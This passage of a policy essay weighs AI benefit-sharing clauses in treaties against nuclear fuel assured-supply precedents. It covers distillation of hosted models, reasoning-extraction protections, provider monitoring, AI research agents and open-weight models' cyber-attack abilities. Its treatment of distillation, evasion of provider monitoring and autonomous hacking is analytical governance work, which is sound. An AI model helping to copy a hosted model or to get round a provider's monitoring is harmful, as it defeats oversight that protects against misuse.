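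Many honest customers would match the first two. The health ministry in the earlier example, sending 10,000 clinic reports a day in the same format, would make 3.65 million requests a year, more than Anthropic attributed to Moonshot. The agencies' advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less useful. A company might accept the risk of occasionally doing this to an innocent customer, but if that customer were a ministry looking for signs of an epidemic, its results would get worse and it might never find out why.

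A government given national access could collect training material without false accounts. If a million citizens each asked five questions a day through a government portal, it would log 16 million exchanges in just over three days. Few of those conversations would be as useful as ones designed for training, but the government could keep them all and pick out the best. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, similarly reports that buying other people's conversations is harder to stop than direct copying.

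Providers can also reveal less in each answer. Zhou describes protections that Anthropic introduced in October 2026 to make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. These probably slow copying, since a student model learns from the written steps. But a doctor who wants to know why the model flagged a patient also needs to see those steps.

### Agents that do AI research

Distillation copies what a model can already do, but an agent that writes training code and runs experiments can help a recipient build something new. It also does some of the work that many governments lack the experienced staff to do.

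The best evidence of how much such agents help comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining data from Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

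The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. If it is right to worry that a written description could help them, it has more reason to worry about customers using the agents themselves.

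Anthropic uses some models internally before releasing them, so its customers do not get everything its researchers have, but the public models are still very capable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the best public models succeed half the time on new tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

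AI models do less well when the work calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's task lengths are 33 times longer than what OpenAI observes in its own work.

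OpenAI's data suggest which skills a recipient could already get this way. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, working without help, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Checking training runs is close to the diagnostic skill engineers used to gain only by watching many runs fail. But somebody still has to decide what to build, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says people continue to set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

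### What a recipient with few chips could do

Research also needs chips for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

Cotra starts from METR's estimate that the overall pace of progress has doubled. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so the search for better methods must have sped up by more than that, perhaps two to three times. If compute stays the same, doubling the pace of this search takes four times as much labour, so the speedup would require four to nine times as much effective labour. Because new ideas become harder to find, Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten times.

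The same formula gives a rough idea of what hosted agents would do for a recipient. Suppose a country has as many researchers as a leading company but only a hundredth of its chips. Without AI help, it would make discoveries at a tenth of the company's pace. If agents multiplied its effective labour by ten, it would reach almost a third of the company's original pace. The country would not catch a company with the same agents and far more chips. But if a treaty stopped the leading companies, the country would eventually catch up if it kept going.

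A country with inexperienced researchers would start further behind, and might use the agents less well. But the formula could also understate the danger, because the agents run on the provider's chips and the recipient can use all of its own for experiments. A limit on delivered chips would therefore restrict a recipient less if the same treaty gave it generous access to agents.

Providers could forbid their agents to work on AI training. This would stop some obvious projects, but the code for a large language model shares much with the code for a crop-disease classifier. A strict ban would therefore block much of the local development that recipients want, while customers could easily get around a loose one by describing their project differently. Providers could instead cap how long an agent works or how many agents a customer runs at once. These caps would hinder a secret research programme,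 but they would also hinder legitimate work such as a ministry rebuilding its tax software.

Delaying access is simpler to enforce. At METR's doubling rate, a one-year delay would leave recipients with agents that can manage tasks of under three hours rather than 27, about a tenth as long. But the best open-weight models may be less than a year behind the frontier, in which case recipients would gain little from signing.

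### Where the separation holds

Sharing money, finished products or narrow tools keeps the benefit separate from the capability. For example, nobody can distil a general model from a tuberculosis detector. There are exceptions, such as software that designs chemicals.

When a general model is hosted, keeping access apart from capability depends on monitoring. A provider that can read requests and close accounts can probably stop some attacks and slow copying of the model. It cannot do either reliably if the treaty promises governments confidentiality.

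Separating access from capability largely fails for agents that can do AI research, because recipients can use the agents to build the capability themselves. The remaining barriers are recipients' shortages of chips and of people with good judgement, and the agents are already reducing the second shortage. A clause that offers these agents would therefore need monitoring of recipients' clusters, which service-sharing seemed to make unnecessary.

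Treaty drafters should therefore name the services they promise, because "access to advanced AI" could mean a translation tool when governments sign and a team of automated researchers three years later.

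## Why recipient states want their own capability

A treaty could list every AI service it promises and still not attract the governments its drafters have in mind. Suppliers generally prefer to offer assured supply, a guarantee of continued access to a product or service instead of the means to produce it. Nuclear suppliers have offered this for decades. Most countries with power reactors are content to buy enriched uranium abroad. A few, including some of those that worried suppliers most, have insisted on an indigenous capability, meaning the ability to produce it themselves.

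### Fear of being cut off

In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent France $1 billion to build Eurodif, an enrichment plant France owned with other European countries. Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that the loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's output, and that Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. Only France ran the plant, so its partners would get fuel without learning how to make it.

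Iran never received any enriched uranium. Its revolutionary government cancelled the contract in 1979 because Ayatollah Khomeini had little interest in nuclear power, and Iran and France then fought over the money until 1991. By the time France agreed to repay $1.6 billion, Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept an indirect 10% stake, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that this gave it no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. By then France was also withholding Iran's dividends, citing UN sanctions.

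Iran listed other complaints in a note reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010). An American company had fuel for the Tehran research reactor ready to ship in 1980, but the US government blocked the export, and Iran did not get back the at least $2 million it had paid. Germany stopped work on fuel for Bushehr the same year. Iran did not mention in the note that it had cancelled the Eurodif contract itself, or that it was holding American diplomats hostage in 1980.

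The dates also weaken the Eurodif complaint, since Iran decided to pursue enrichment about six years before France refused to deliver. The blocked shipments of 1980, however, came early enough to influence that decision. Iran later told the IAEA that it had turned to the black market because it could not get most fuel-cycle technology openly. Whatever Iran's original motive, the grievance made it harder to persuade Iran to accept later offers. When governments met in Vienna in 2009 to arrange foreign fuel for the Tehran reactor, Iran objected to France's involvement because France had failed to deliver in the past, The Hindu reported.

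### Rights and status

Iran also argues that it has a legal right to enrich. It reads the "inalienable right" in Article IV of the NPT as covering every step of fuel production, according to MP-IDSA's *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'*. Goldston (2025) writes in *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?* that most IAEA members think the article implies a right to enrichment.

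The NPT does not mention enrichment. Ford (2009) argues in *Obama's chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights* that the treaty gives states a right to nuclear energy itself, not to any technology they happen to want. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025) take a similar view in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*. But when the treaty was new, the US arms control chief William Foster took a more permissive view. He told the Senate that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if it was under safeguards (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2008).

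A state may be free to enrich uranium without being entitled to anyone's help, and much of the dispute comes from treating these two claims as one. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, by former State Department official Goodman (2026), finds support for this reading in the negotiating record. Several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out rights to fuel-cycle technology and a duty to supply fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States also made clear that "the fullest possible exchange" would not oblige suppliers to provide anything. This seems the best reading of the text, though it is also the one that suits suppliers.

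Governments would still resent limits on enrichment and reprocessing even if their legal rights were clear. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable fuel supplies for countries that gave up both activities, while countries that already had such plants would have kept them. Some governments suspected an attempt to take away their rights. The Federation of American Scientists' *NPT 40 Years Later and Beyond* lists national pride among the reasons for holding on to Article IV, alongside distrust of suppliers and the wish for a latent weapons capability. It adds that the nuclear-armed states' failure to disarm gives others little reason to accept further limits, a complaint that a fuel guarantee does not address.

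### Industry and bargaining power

Saudi Arabia at first intended to buy its nuclear fuel abroad. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Saudi Arabia later argued that it should process its own uranium and sell the fuel at a higher price. Making fuel could bring skilled jobs and export income, which a country that imports its fuel gives up even if deliveries never fail.

Saudi Arabia also gained from holding out. It refused to renounce enrichment during more than a decade of negotiations with the United States. In July 2026 the two governments signed an agreement that could permit enrichment after a two-year joint study. Arms Control Association (2026) says the agreement would limit enrichment to 5% uranium-235, though a second study could raise the limit to 20%. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI expected the agreement to take effect in December.

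Other states may now ask for more. South Korea is negotiating with the United States over enrichment after President Trump dropped long-standing American opposition in November 2025. A government that accepts assured supply early might therefore get a worse deal than one that refuses, so even states that don't want a bomb have a reason to wait.

### Telling a weapons option from the other motives

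Governments rarely admit to wanting a weapons option, and most would have several motives for wanting their own capability. Suppliers can learn something about a government's motives by offering what would satisfy each innocent one and seeing whether the government accepts.

| Stated or likely motive | Offer that should satisfy it | Behaviour that would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure supply | Several years' fuel, stored on the country's own territory | Refusing the stockpile, or building a plant with few reactors to supply |
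| Industry and jobs | Contracts for local firms, or a share in a profitable plant | Carrying on when the plant would clearly lose money |
| Status | The same rules for neighbours and rivals | Demanding exceptions that comparable countries do not have |
| Bargaining power | The concession it seeks, such as a defence pact | Carrying on after it has the concession |

A government that wanted a weapons option would probably turn down all of these, or accept them and keep the programme. It would also have more reason to hide facilities and to enrich beyond what its reactors need. Iran did both, and Russia was already supplying fuel for Iran's only operating power reactor. Fear of a cut-off is therefore a poor explanation for the whole programme, though the fear had some basis.

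The Saudi evidence is more mixed. An IAEA co-publication described mining the country's known uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic", which undermines the export argument. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb. Saudi Arabia has also refused the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement, ratified by 144 states, that helps the IAEA look for undeclared sites. But the Arms Control Association finds no evidence that the kingdom has broken its treaty obligations. Refusing the protocol does not prove bad intent either, since Brazil has also refused it and enriches uranium but has not built a weapon.

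These tests would work less well for AI. An enrichment plant with no reactors to supply looks suspicious, but almost any country can find civilian work for a large cluster of chips. Refusing monitoring might be the most useful sign, though a government might also refuse because it wanted to protect medical records.

### Countries that accepted foreign fuel

The United Arab Emirates shows that assured supply can work. In 2009 it became the first American partner to accept a binding ban on enrichment and reprocessing in a nuclear cooperation agreement, according to the U.S. government's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009). It has since built four large reactors, which produce about a quarter of its electricity.

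The United Arab Emirates had already chosen to forgo uranium enrichment and reprocessing in a 2008 white paper, so the American offer may not have changed its decision. It also protected itself by securing a guarantee of terms no less favourable than those the United States gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, so the Saudi deal could allow it to renegotiate the ban. As a further protection, its nuclear company signed contracts in 2012 with six suppliers of uranium and fuel services, including French and Russian firms.

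The IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails. That is enough to run one large reactor for about three years. The conditions for buying it are strict. A country must have lost its supply in exceptional circumstances and be unable to buy fuel elsewhere. The IAEA must have found no diversion of the country's declared nuclear material, and its board must not be considering any safeguards problem there. The buyer pays the full cost of replacing the stock and may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel. According to the IAEA, the buyer does not have to give up enrichment.

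The IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank began operating in December 2019. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* later reported that, according to the plant hosting the bank, nobody had asked for fuel. This could mean that the ordinary market works well and the bank is a sensible reserve, but it does not show that the bank has persuaded anyone to give up enrichment. The bank's rules would also exclude a country like Iran, whose safeguards record is in dispute, even though suppliers would most like such a country to rely on foreign fuel.

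### Why a strong supplier is hard to trust

A fuel supply guarantee is most valuable from a supplier with large reserves, advanced technology and influence over other sellers. These strengths also allow the supplier to stop deliveries and discourage other sellers from making up the shortfall. Recipients cannot simply ask the supplier to give up that power, because a bargain that exchanges fuel for restraint needs a penalty for cheating, and cutting off the fuel is the obvious one. But they have no assurance that the supplier will cut off fuel only when they cheat.

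The recipient's bargaining position also weakens after it signs, because the supplier can demand more once the recipient has closed its own programme and built hospitals or power stations that depend on the foreign service. Dennis and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal of AI benefits could leave a country more vulnerable than it was before the offer.

Even a sincere supplier may be unable to bind its successors. The United States promised fuel for India's Tarapur power station, and India agreed to use only American enriched uranium there until 1993 (Parliament of India, 1981). India's 1974 nuclear test turned American opinion against the arrangement. A shipment due in September 1977 was late because Congress was considering a new non-proliferation law, according to a statement to the Parliament of India (1978). President Jimmy Carter told Indian legislators in January 1978 that the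 fuel would come. Two months later he signed the law, which required inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, and India would not accept them. The United States halted nuclear exports to India within a few years of the test (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, 2010). Americans could reasonably say that India had broken the spirit of the bargain first, but other buyers learned that Congress could change the terms of a signed contract.

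### What governments want from AI

Many governments have asked for the means to build AI as well as access to it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about sixty countries signed a statement that called for wider access to AI and less market concentration. The United States and Britain did not sign. Two months later, about fifty African governments endorsed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. In July 2025, the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, India and China, issued a statement that defended each state's right to benefit from AI and regulate it under its own laws.

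In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose topics include open AI models and gaps in national capacity. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced a voluntary charter on spreading basic AI resources. These texts are diplomatic compromises, so they are only a rough guide to what any one government would accept in a treaty.

Budgets are better evidence that states want their own capability. In 2024, India approved about $1.2 billion over five years for a national AI programme, the largest share of it for computing. By late 2025, it was offering researchers and start-ups subsidised time on about 38,000 chips. Canada committed 2 billion Canadian dollars to domestic computing, the European Union planned to put €20 billion into a few very large computing centres, and South Korea chose five teams to compete to build national models. These sums are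 large for public research but small for frontier AI. In 2025, the four biggest American technology companies together invested roughly as much each day as India had set aside for five years.

Some of these projects serve needs that foreign suppliers neglect. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model trained on more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh. The largest version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. Officials could grant an exception, but a government with similar plans would still see the limit as a sacrifice.

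Hosted fine-tuning could meet much of the demand for local languages, but foreigners would hold the data. Dennis and colleagues point out that self-determination matters to communities as well as states, citing Māori and First Nations efforts to control data about their own people. They also raise the concern that automation could erode poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. A country that lost call-centre jobs to a foreign model would still have the service, but the income would go abroad.

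### When access to AI has been cut off

Fear of losing access has some basis here too. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded users in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their main models. Unlike Syria, China could rely on its own models.

Friendly countries have also had their access to US technology limited or threatened. The US chip rule of January 2025, later abandoned, would have limited imports even by Switzerland and Poland. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the company, although India had not adopted those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 made no exception for allies.

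Of these cut-offs, only the country bans lasted long, and a health ministry could probably have switched to another provider. The risk would be greater if a treaty concentrated advanced AI in a few approved facilities, because there would be fewer alternatives.

### Ways to reduce dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that "sharing" may recreate dependency, particularly if the United States uses it to strengthen its own dominance. They want access that does not depend too heavily on American or Chinese control, and suggest that India could use its huge market to demand it. On this view, an offer limited to services is a form of control even when the supplier means well. This is a fair criticism of a service that one government can stop at will, but a less persuasive argument for giving everyone the model weights, because the danger from misuse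 would remain.

*Having several suppliers* is the simplest remedy, and it transfers no extra capability. After the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear plant, France took over in 1982. An AI customer could similarly keep its data and software compatible with more than one model. But two American companies answer to the same government, so at least one supplier should be based outside the United States. Competition can also weaken safety, because a customer that loses access for misuse can go to a less careful provider.

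*Shared control of the off switch* would leave the model with the supplier but require an international panel to approve any long suspension. The supplier could still stop a suspected attack at once, for perhaps three days, while the panel reviewed the evidence. This addresses the fear that a supplier will use the switch in an unrelated dispute. However, the panel could not force the supplier to keep its data centres on. The supplier could deposit money that the recipient would receive after a wrongful cut-off, which would at least make such a cut-off expensive.

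*Escrow*, in which a neutral body holds a copy of the weights, gives stronger protection. If the body released the copy to the recipient, the transfer would be permanent, and a political quarrel could trigger the proliferation the treaty was meant to prevent. Having the neutral body run the model itself and keep serving the recipient would be safer, but it would still create another copy to steal, and that copy would become outdated unless the supplier updated it.

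*Local hosting without weight access* resembles the "black box" enrichment plant that the United States might build and run in Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association warns that information about the technology could leak to Saudi officials, or that the government could seize the plant after a quarrel. Encrypted weights on local machines carry the same risks. Local hosting offers better privacy and keeps working if an undersea cable fails, but a supplier that has to renew the keys can still shut the model off.

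Shared ownership does little for a state unless it brings control over operations, as Iran found with Eurodif. The Arms Control Association notes that Eurodif's other European partners could struggle to judge decisions, such as whether to invest in new equipment, because only France had the enrichment technology. Recipients of AI would need votes on suspensions and enough technical staff to understand what they were voting on. Training such staff would spread some know-how, though much less than handing over the model weights.

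A state cannot stockpile a hosted model's future answers the way it can stockpile nuclear fuel. The nearest substitute is an older open-weight model, which anyone can already download, kept ready on local machines for hospitals and other essential services. It would perform worse than the hosted model, but it would give the recipient time to find another supplier.

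## What a clause adds when AI spreads without it

A country that keeps an open-weight model in reserve already has, for free, much of what a benefit-sharing clause could offer. The main argument that such clauses are fairly harmless is therefore that abilities only the leading companies have today will soon reach most governments anyway, because other developers publish strong models and training gets cheaper every year. If a ministry is refused a model in January and can download an equally good one in June, the refusal has delayed its access by five months and made its government resentful.

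The argument depends on how long countries would really have to wait, which varies with the ability and the country.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by finding when a closed model first did as well. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

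The result depends a good deal on the test. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, and at least three evaluators compared it with earlier closed models. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a general index of benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute concentrated on hacking in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

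| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model that did about as well | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index of benchmarks | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| US government tests of general ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| US government tests of cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK government tests of specific cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK government simulations of a whole network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

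Despite the short lag, GLM-5.2 scored only 51 on the general index, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model of the day, scored 60.

Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably more accurate. CAISI (2026) had similarly put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier in May. Six months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag, but anything from three to ten months has some support.

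Running these models is often cheap. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. For larger models, UK AISI put the cost of a long simulated network attack at about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

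### Why training the same ability gets cheaper

A country that did not want to wait for somebody else's release could train its own model, and this too becomes easier with time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process in two steps. Money buys computing operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware. Operations then produce performance, at a rate that depends on the training methods:

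performance = methods(hardware(money))

Hardware and methods both improve, so a given sum buys more performance each year. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The *access effect* is that any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that any fixed budget, including that of the richest companies, produces a better model.

If a company can spend $1 billion on a training run, a government can spend $10 million, and costs fall by three-quarters each year, an ability that costs $1 billion today will come within the government's budget in about 40 months. By then, the company's $1 billion will buy what would cost $100 billion today, so the company will still reach each new ability first.

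The evidence suggests that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls roughly fourfold a year. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to a set accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the result for a tenth of that, a fall of just over threefold a year. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly trend that covers only improvements in training methods. Chips have also doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, which brings the combined fall to a little over fourfold a year.

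Individual comparisons can suggest much larger savings. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, which was released less than seven months later and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5 took 86 times less computation, whereas the threefold trend would predict a saving of less than half. But Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, and some developers use their computing power more efficiently than others. Moonshot may also have saved effort through distillation. The comparison is poor evidence of a general trend, though it suggests that a developer arriving second may need surprisingly little computation.

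Even at these rates, cheaper training spreads AI much more slowly than publishing weights does. The government in the example would need more than three years to train the model itself, but could download an equivalent after about six months. AI spreads as fast as it does mainly because companies choose to release their models' weights.

### American companies running Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) documented this spread in a November report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory.

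According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so sales figures would show almost none of this use.

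These companies could easily have bought access to the best American models. They chose Chinese ones because they were cheap, good enough and easy to adapt, qualities a poorer country would also look for. Businesses elsewhere have made the same choice. The News quotes the chief executive of Germany's Siemens as seeing "no disadvantages" in using Chinese open-source AI to train its own models.

The House report is limited evidence about benefit-sharing clauses, though. Its three technology companies are rich and have plenty of engineers, so they are not typical recipients. Most of what the committees found is also ordinary diffusion, such as AI that answers questions about holiday bookings, rather than the spread of dangerous capability. A more relevant example in the report is the attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October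 2026. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### Counting the months a clause adds

A simple model makes the argument easier to test. Let L be the number of months until a recipient would get an ability without the clause, and d the number of months until the clause delivers it. Then:

added exposure = max(0, L − d) months

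The clause adds nothing if it delivers an ability after the recipient would have had it anyway. The numbers in the table are illustrative. The recipient without chips is a country that cannot rent them and would need three years to get its own.

| Transfer | L | d | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier model, to a recipient with chips | 6 | 1 | 5 months |
| The same model after a half-year delay | 6 | 6 | None |
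| One-year-old model, to a recipient with chips | 0 | 1 | None |
| One-year-old model's weights only, to a recipient without chips | 36 | 36 | None |
| One-year-old model's weights and the chips to run it, to the same recipient | 36 | 1 | 35 months |

The table supports the argument that sharing adds little for a country with chips. A current model brings the danger forward by a few months, and an older one not at all. A country without chips gets nothing usable from the weights alone, but weights and chips together bring the danger forward by almost three years. L therefore depends on the recipient's other resources, so an older model that is harmless in one transfer can be significant in another.

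The model counts every month as equally dangerous, although a month of hosted access, with a provider reading the logs, should be safer than a month with the weights. It also leaves out what the recipient does with a head start. A government could use five months with a strong hacking AI to break into networks and remain there for years. The model also covers only one recipient. If a thief stole the weights and sold them, the buyer's months would have to be counted separately.

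Using a single best guess for L, such as its average, also almost always makes a transfer look safer than it is. If an equivalent open-weight model is equally likely to be available now or in twelve months, and the clause delivers after six, the average of L is six months and the formula gives no added exposure. But the clause has an even chance of adding six months of exposure, so officials should expect three.

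### Lags in particular dangerous abilities

General indexes are weak evidence of whether a model can do one specific dangerous thing. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 overall, and in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. But when the testers gave it 41 real software flaws to exploit, it never achieved the most severe result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The leading models did this in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

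In July 2026, then, a clause that shared a leading closed model would have delivered an ability that no open-weight model was known to have, even though the average lag looked small. The gap did not last. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks without human help. It compared the model's strength in this area to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to a limited group.

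The House committees concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The gap still seems to be about that long, since Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. But a model six months behind the frontier can now do more damage than before.

Other dangerous abilities may follow a different pattern. UK AISI warns against generalizing to them from its cyber results, and estimating L for help with pathogens would require separate tests. A clause based on the general average could be too strict about some abilities and far too generous with others.

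### Chips and skilled people spread more slowly

Anyone can copy software quickly, but the other things a clause might offer, such as computing power, are scarcer. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. A government in one of those countries can download a model the day it is released but still be unable to run more than a few copies at once, let alone train a successor.

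Experienced staff are also scarce, so L is likely to be much longer for a working cluster, or a team that can run one, than for last year's model weights.

This complicates the ranking of transfers by how easily a supplier can take them back. Chips look safer than weights by that measure, but they are the missing input for many countries and, unlike many weights, can't be downloaded for free. A cautious supplier could reasonably be more relaxed about old weights and stricter about chips.

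### A treaty that works raises the stakes

All the short lags so far have depended on companies continuing to train frontier models and publish weights. The drafts by MIRI and others aim to stop frontier training, and the November draft's limits would also prevent new open-weight models from catching up with today's closed ones. L would then be much longer for any ability that was still private when the treaty took effect.

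Training a model like Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues' draft would allow. As a rough estimate, if training methods stayed on trend and the computation needed fell to a third each year, a developer working at that limit could reproduce a similar model after about 68 months. A clause that delivered the model after one month would therefore add about 67 months of exposure. If an equivalent open-weight model arrived after six months anyway, the clause would add only five.

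The wait could be shorter or longer than 68 months. The comparison between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 suggests that an efficient developer could start from a much lower figure and finish years sooner. A state that cheated could also exceed the limit. But the draft would ban research into better methods, and if that ban held, the access effect would slow down and the wait would grow.

A halt would also weaken the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to stay ahead as capabilities spread, so they can use stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Developers who obeyed a halt would stop advancing, while anyone who continued in secret would keep catching up with them.

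Models that anyone could already download would remain available with or without a treaty. For abilities at or below that level, L stays at zero for recipients with chips, and negotiators could share equivalent models without adding exposure. But for abilities between those of the best public model and the best private one on that day, a negotiator cannot consistently promise that a treaty will stop them from spreading and also defend sharing them by arguing that they will spread anyway.

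L could grow even without a treaty, because companies decide whether to release their models openly and, in China, government policy partly shapes that decision. The House committees say that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did so, the argument from rapid spread would weaken within months.

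### What a few months are worth

People who favour sharing can accept most of these complications and still think the clause is worthwhile. Their strongest argument is that refusing to share protects a lead of about half a year but loses goodwill that the leading countries would need for decades. A government that is refused downloads a Chinese model instead, which no provider monitors, and learns that the countries asking it to accept limits were not prepared to offer much. A supplier that offered hosted access would see at least some of what the government did with it. This argument is fairly persuasive for older models and for countries that can already run open ones.

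The case for holding back is that half a year can be very useful to people who have prepared for it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that defend software. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical programs before attackers had a comparable model. UK AISI calls the lag "preparation time". Even Z.ai, whose business depends on open release, planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

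Defenders do not always use the time well. A developer who finds a flaw still has to write a fix and get it onto people's computers. In the controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on six versions of Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats the wave of serious flaws disclosed in October as the start of AI's cyber risks materialising. But Lambert also sees reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing software.

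Export controls rest on a similar bet that delay will help. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* describes a House panel that wanted the United States to tighten controls on Chinese AI companies while also preparing for those controls to fail. These aims are consistent, because controls that eventually fail may still delay an attack until defences are ready. It is hard to establish how much the chip controls have delayed Chinese developers, because nobody can observe what they would have built with unlimited chips.

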